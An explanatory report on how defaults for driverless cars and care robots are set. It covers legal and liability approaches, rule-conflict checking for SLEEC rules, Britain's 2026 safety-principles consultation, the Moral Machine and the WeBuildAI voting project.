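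These principles settle much about emergencies, and they bar a company from sacrificing a bystander because its software predicts a better total outcome. They help less with the taxi. Under the fourth principle, the taxi should get moving unless the risk is unreasonable, but the dispute is about how much risk is unreasonable. D'Amato and colleagues also count only collisions as harm when deciding whether a car may break a rule, so under their approach no amount of delay could justify crossing a solid line.

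The law can also permit a manoeuvre without specifying how long a car should wait before making it. D'Amato and colleagues would let a car treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and drive round it when this is reasonably safe. WardsAuto's *Autonomous Cars Will Need Ethics, Morals and NASCAR Mode* asks how long a self-driving car should wait behind a stalled one before it crosses the line, which this permission does not specify.

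Experts disagree about how strictly to follow the law, too. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an interview, argues that an automated vehicle should break a rule only when it needs to avoid a collision. The 18 specialists Suryana and colleagues interviewed were more flexible about the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, doubt that existing law is enough. They argue that vehicle design needs political consensus as well as moral reasoning, and that deploying the technology before adapting the law would be reckless.

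D'Amato and colleagues concede that strict compliance may reduce mobility. They advise a developer who thinks a rule is bad to raise it with regulators, because this allows more public input than letting each company choose which laws to follow. They would therefore settle the hard cases through a public process, which brings them closer to Dobbe and colleagues than their remark about philosophical debate suggests.

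### Testing for common sense

A driving test for humans is short because examiners presume that a new driver has common sense. De Freitas, Censi, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* that automated vehicles should not be presumed to have it. They want road-rules tests to include common sense, and propose that a vehicle's behaviour should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

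A taxi that blocks a lane for 20 minutes with no visible cause would fail such a test, because other drivers could not predict or explain its behaviour. The criteria are less helpful for choosing between a 3-minute limit and a 9-minute one. They can also conflict, since a single limit for every street is uniform but may be unreasonable outside a fire station. Britain's legal standard of a "careful and competent" driver also leaves room for judgement.

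Test designers could look to human behaviour to decide which defaults are acceptable. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method that selects a small number of test cases from a large database of human driving, covering both everyday situations and rare dangerous ones. This should work well for merging or braking, where the database shows what people do. It would reveal little about how long an automated vehicle should wait for a control room, because human drivers don't use control rooms.

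### Can liability correct bad defaults?

Courts can penalise a bad default after it has hurt someone, so nobody needs to foresee every situation, and a company that pays for injuries has a reason to prevent them. In Florida, the law presumes that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent, but D'Amato and colleagues cite a 1985 decision under which an unexpected or illegal stop by the vehicle in front can rebut that presumption. A company whose taxis stop in live lanes might therefore lose cases it would otherwise win. Juries often decide what counts as reasonable care, so liability also gives non-experts a say.

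It is a slow way to write rules, though. D'Amato and colleagues point out that very few traffic violations reach an appeal court, and that a state court's ruling holds only in that state.

Liability also works much better for injuries than for delay. Suppose one lane stop in 10,000 leads to a crash for which the company pays $200,000, an average of $20 a stop. In the earlier example, a 20-minute stop delays other people by a total of 50 hours, worth $1,000 at $20 an hour. The company pays none of this, because courts seldom compensate drivers for time lost in traffic.

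Companies may even have an incentive to make their taxis wait longer. A passenger who gets hurt when the taxi drives on can sue, but a hundred people who arrive late because it waited probably cannot. A city could offset this by charging companies for each minute their cars block a lane, much as London charges utility companies for digging up its busiest roads. But it would then have to decide what a minute of other people's time is worth.

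## How have affected people taken part in setting defaults, and what did it change?

A city that wanted residents to help decide how much a blocked lane should count could learn from several earlier exercises. Engineers have asked patients and carers what a care robot should do, Britain's government has held workshops on driverless cars, and a food charity has let donors and recipients vote on how to distribute food. The exercises differ most in how much was still undecided when the participants joined.

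### From a principle to an "unless" clause

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for users, carers, lawyers and engineers to turn principles such as privacy into rules that a robot can follow. The paper calls them SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are based on.

One principle can lead to very different rules. For a care robot, respect for dignity might mean addressing someone as "Professor" or "Rabbi", keeping their medical details confidential, or letting them make their own tea. It might also mean leaving doors open so they can move about, or helping them put on religious dress.

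The main example in the paper is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. It can recognise speech, open the curtains and call a support team. The process has five stages:

1. The group chooses the principles that matter for the task, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. It picks something practical to stand for each principle and matches it to what the robot can do. Following instructions stands for autonomy, which gives a preliminary rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
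3. It looks for ways in which the rule could cause harm or offence. Here, neighbours might see the user undressed.
4. It decides which principle matters more in that situation and adds an exception. The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why.
5. It examines the new rule for further problems. A refusal could upset the user, so the group adds another exception: if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all.

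The finished rule is a default with two exceptions, the second of which overrides the first. The group could add more, such as one that allows open curtains at night when the lights are off. Townsend and colleagues don't think any list can be complete, so they advise stopping when another round is unlikely to improve the rule.

The last exception is a good argument for involving users in setting defaults. The robot opens the curtains for someone who is upset and undressed, and that person may regret it a minute later. A user or carer might suggest that the robot offer a dressing gown first. The exception also relies on software to recognise distress from a voice or a face, and people may disagree about whether they want a robot to do that.

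Townsend and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. They value discussion because it makes the resulting rules more legitimate, and they accept that it may expose deeper disagreements instead of resolving them.

### Checking the rules against one another

A group that writes rules one at a time can easily produce two that clash. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for such clashes before anyone builds the robot. Its example is ALMI, a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help in an emergency. The team chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

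Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

The two rules can conflict, though each seems sensible. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the alarm rule requires a call by the third minute after the fall, but the other rule forbids one until the fourth.

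A program called SLEEC-TK finds conflicts like this by translating the rules into a formal language and comparing them in pairs. It also finds redundant rules. For example, a rule to call within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm would add nothing to the rule above.

Another program, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set of rules against a list of things the robot must never do and a list of things it must still be able to do. The check showed that the fall rule was too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for help for someone who was unconscious after a fall.

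Calinescu and colleagues fixed both faults. In the revised rule, a refusal counts only if the person is responsive, and it prevents a call for only 1 minute. The robot therefore needs a new way to tell whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

The shorter ban removes the conflict with the smoke alarm, because the robot now always has at least a minute when it is allowed to call. Under the original rule, it had no such time if the alarm went off in the first two minutes after the fall.

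But this repair also weakens a refusal, which used to protect someone from an unwanted call for four minutes and now does so for only one. Letting a smoke alarm override the ban would have removed the conflict without weakening the refusal, and Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm this priority when they describe the robot's control software. Although a computer can find the conflict, the people who might be lying on the floor are better placed to choose between the repairs.

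Another tool checks the robot's design against the agreed rules. In one example, engineers had let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The tool produced a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot took more than four minutes to call for help.

Developers may also find that they cannot satisfy the rules, or that the people consulted cannot agree on them. In either case, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the project and count this as a good outcome. This gives participants power in principle, but the method does not specify whose disagreement is enough to stop a robot. Neither paper tests whether rules made this way lead to better care.

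### Britain consults on "careful and competent" driving

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. Parliament had therefore set a minimum standard before the consultation began, but the government could still choose a higher one and had to decide what "careful and competent" meant in practice.

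The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on three options for the safety standard: automated vehicles should be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

The UK government's summary of responses (2026) reports 80 replies to a call for evidence in the summer of 2025, 65 of them from organisations. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, 9 insurers and 7 vehicle or technology developers, but none was listed as a disability group. Even so, several respondents worried that automated vehicles might fail to recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs. Of the 59 who answered a question about a principle of equality and fairness,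 85% wanted one.

The government also commissioned six workshops, described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). They brought together 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a village in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. Most drivers thought that the majority of British motorists were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed.

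Surveys before and after the workshops showed a large change of mind.

| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles? | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38 | 73 |
| Not sure | 45 | 17 |
| No | 17 | 11 |

The organisers showed participants a graph that placed "careful and competent" driving well above the average. According to the Department for Transport, people accepted the benchmark only when they understood it this way. The survey is therefore evidence that people will support a high standard, but not that they would support whatever level a regulator later accepts under the same name. At the end, many still found "careful and competent" vague, and some preferred "safe" to "careful" because they thought safety was easier to measure.

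Participants also objected to manufacturers checking their own vehicles, or "marking their own homework". Of the 84 participants, 35 said they would trust independent certification or audits most. Data on real-world safety came second, with 16.

### What the answers changed

The draft statement, published in June 2026 in the UK government's consultation document (2026), contains ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

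1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits it was designed for
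10. suit the territory where it operates.

The clearest sign of public influence is that the principles describe behaviour. Workshop participants and many of the people who replied in writing had discussed anticipating hazards and giving cyclists room, but hardly ever casualty rates. The sixth principle also keeps part of the fairness principle by requiring vehicles to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

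Other requests had less effect. Some respondents wanted a principle that vehicles should be explainable, and people in the workshops wanted to know how vehicles would handle uncertain situations. The government decided to deal with explainability elsewhere in the regulations. It also set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, although some people in both exercises had asked for a higher one.

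The consultation document gives reasons for this choice. Nobody had defined a higher standard in a way that a regulator could test. The new UN rules for automated driving already use the careful and competent driver as their benchmark, so a stricter British standard would add requirements for developers. That could delay vehicles that might save lives.

The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets would be too small to show whether they met it. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the American cities where it operates have a crash involving serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That would take 14 years for twenty cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year.

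This is a strong argument against using such a target to authorise a new vehicle, but a much weaker one against using it in the annual review of vehicles already on the road, which the Act also requires. Large fleets will eventually produce enough data, and less serious crashes happen often enough to give an earlier indication.

A driver in Leicester suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and other participants liked the idea. Such a benchmark may be a middle way between a number and a vague phrase. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

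The ten principles specify almost nothing about fallbacks. The ninth requires a vehicle to have "appropriate strategies" for when it might exceed its limits, but doesn't specify where it should stop or how long it may block a lane. A company could satisfy this wording with either a 3-minute or a 9-minute wait.

Industry groups disagreed somewhat about how much more detail the statement needs. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, argued that no single metric would work for every automated vehicle in every setting, and that the statement should mainly reassure the public. ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (September 2026) but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics. Many workshop participants had wanted much the same.

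Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. The government expects the wider regulations to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to ask the public about driverless cars was the Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each session presents 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed and the visitor must choose who dies. The choice might be between two elderly pedestrians and a child, or between the passengers and a person crossing on red.

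Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The strength of these preferences varied by country, and the countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and China. In the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America, people had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

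Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues later used answers from 1.3 million people to build software that modelled each person's preferences. The software could then use these models to cast votes on people's behalf in a new dilemma.

German lawmakers did not follow the votes when they passed a 2021 law that forbids automated vehicles to weigh human lives by personal characteristics. A German government commission on automated driving had already rejected any distinction between potential victims by age or sex in 2017. The public may not have wanted these distinctions as much as the results suggest. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option of treating everyone equally, most chose it.

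The dilemmas also have little to do with everyday defaults. De Freitas and colleagues, who proposed the common-sense driving tests, criticise them as a poor guide to ordinary driving. A real car can seldom determine a pedestrian's age for certain, let alone who will die if it swerves, and it can usually brake. The Moral Machine did include one question about defaults, whether the car should stay on course or swerve when everything else was equal. People slightly preferred it to stay on course, and this was the weakest of the nine preferences the researchers measured.

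The survey is still useful as evidence of how views differ between cultures. A company that copied the majority view from one region would offend people in another, and a worldwide average might suit nobody. But Waymo could not have used the survey to decide what its cars should do at a dark traffic signal, because none of the questions covered delay, uncertainty or waiting for help.

### Who speaks for a horse?

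Defaults also affect animals, which can take part only through people who speak for them. Drivers in the Norfolk workshop wanted automated vehicles to recognise horses and to watch for wildlife and farm animals. One respondent to the call for evidence wondered whether the fairness principle should cover animals too.

The draft British principles do not mention animals. Horses get some protection through the first principle, because under the Highway Code drivers should pass them at no more than 10 miles an hour and leave at least 2 metres of space. This mainly protects the rider. No such rule covers deer or hedgehogs, and they have no road-user group to ask for one.

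The German commission put human life first. That rules out swerving into a pedestrian to save a dog, but it doesn't settle whether a car on an empty country road should slow down at dusk, which would delay the passengers by a few minutes and might spare many animals.

### Letting stakeholders vote on a rule

Participants had much more control in WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food to organisations that feed people. Someone at the charity had to choose which organisation received each donation. Deciding how to make that choice is like setting many other defaults, because the same rule would apply to thousands of cases and nobody would debate each one.

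The researchers asked staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to build models of their own priorities. In one method, a participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and time since the last delivery, and software inferred a rule from the answers. In the other, the participant wrote a scoring rule directly. Participants could then choose which of the two rules represented them better.

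For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none.

The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave staff 46%, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. These weights would matter in a hypothetical choice between a nearby shelter, a pantry in a poor district and a kitchen that has had no food for weeks.

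| Group | Share of the vote | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | Pantry | Shelter | Kitchen |
| Recipients | 24% | Kitchen | Pantry | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19% | Shelter | Pantry | Kitchen |
| Donors | 11% | Shelter | Kitchen | Pantry |

With these shares, the pantry wins with 1.35 points to the shelter's 1.06 and the kitchen's 0.59. If all four groups had equal votes, the shelter would win with 1.25 points to the pantry's 1. Each group's ranking is the same in both cases, so the winner depends on how much each group's vote counts.

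Lee and colleagues tested the voting rule on past donations and compared the results with the charity's actual choices. The rule sent more food to poor areas where food was hard to get, and spread it more evenly, without making the volunteers travel further. Participants also came to see the process as fairer, and the work exposed inconsistencies in the staff's past decisions.

This is the best evidence here that participation can improve a default as well as make people feel better about it. But the test used old data, and the charity was unusually well suited to the method because its groups were easy to identify and broadly shared a goal, whereas a driverless taxi company and the people stuck behind its cars don't share one.

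### How much power did participants have?

The exercises can be compared by what was at stake for the people who ran them.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they could decide | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI care robot | Potential users, carers and specialists | Which tasks to support and, in principle, the rules | The rules gained exceptions and the robot needed new abilities |
| British safety principles | 80 respondents, mostly organisations, and 84 members of the public | Nothing directly, but they could comment on the standard | The principles describe behaviour, but the standard stayed at the legal minimum |
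| Moral Machine | Millions of volunteers online | Nothing | No car or law is known to follow the votes |
| WeBuildAI | Staff, donors, volunteers and recipients of one charity | What counted, and whose vote counted most | A new rule that favoured poorer areas in tests |

Critics have long objected to consulting people without giving them power over the decision. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder and classed consultation as tokenism, because officials remain free to ignore what they hear. In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning, in which a company collects people's views mainly to make a product look legitimate.

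This objection applies only partly to the British exercise. A government answers to voters and has to weigh the interests of people who did not attend, so it should not simply adopt what 84 people prefer. The British government also published both sets of findings, including criticism of its preferred phrase, and explained why it had turned down the alternatives. Critics can therefore see much more of how the decision was made than they could if a company had held a private focus group.

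Still, it is hard to identify a decision that the public forced on a reluctant government. Writing the principles as behaviours suited regulators, who can test behaviour before a vehicle goes on sale. The government did not adopt the options that would have cost developers most, such as a higher standard.

### Are the right people in the room?

The Moral Machine attracted millions of people, but they were not a representative group. They had found the experiment online, in English or in translation, and were disproportionately young, male and educated. The British workshops were much smaller but included non-drivers and villagers, whom an online survey about cars could easily miss.

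Small groups can also miss people by chance. If one person in 50 uses a wheelchair, a random group of 84 has about an 18% chance of including no wheelchair users, and will probably include only one or two. Organisers who want to know how a stopped taxi affects wheelchair users need to deliberately invite several. The workshop researchers acknowledge that their sample was not representative and recommend a larger follow-up survey.

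Even a perfect sample would include people who want incompatible things. In Norfolk, non-drivers wanted automated vehicles to always follow the Highway Code except to avoid an accident. Drivers there wanted the vehicles to cross road markings when necessary, and worried that excessive caution would frustrate the people behind. The draft principles mostly match what the non-drivers wanted.

Discussion might have narrowed this gap, but the two groups never met. Meeting separately seems to have been worthwhile because it let non-drivers speak freely about how unsafe they feel. Both groups could then have discussed a particular case in a joint session, such as a cyclist on a road with a solid line. If they still disagreed, a vote like the one in Pittsburgh would produce an answer, though someone would have to decide how much weight to give pedestrians' votes.

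### Can people judge what they have never seen?

Most people in Britain have never encountered a driverless car, and many underestimate the dangers of ordinary ones. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. People who think the roads are safer than they are may demand too much of driverless cars.

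The usual remedy is to inform people first. The workshops gave participants casualty figures and a chance to question an expert, and support for the benchmark nearly doubled. A sceptic could object that the organisers chose the information. Nobody in the workshops had sat behind a stalled taxi for 20 minutes, so participants had no particular reason to bring up delay. More time also helps, and in 2018 the Department for Transport had run a longer dialogue on the same technology, in which more than 150 people in five places each attended three workshops.

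People can probably give better advice about defaults once they have experienced the system. San Francisco residents could now give far more useful advice about dark traffic signals than any group could have given before the blackout. Participants in Leicester recognised that their demands for evidence might change once the vehicles became familiar. A regulator could therefore consult people before a pilot begins and again a few months into it.

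Consulting people twice takes more work, and so does every extra rule. A set of 50 SLEEC rules contains 1,225 pairs that might conflict. Software can check them all, but people have to discuss each conflict it finds. Few carers have time for that, and most of the conflicts will be technical details they would happily leave to engineers.

It makes more sense to ask people only about the few numbers that change who bears a burden. For the care robot, someone could ask residents how long it should wait after a fall if they have told it not to call for help. Residents would not need to read formal rules to answer.
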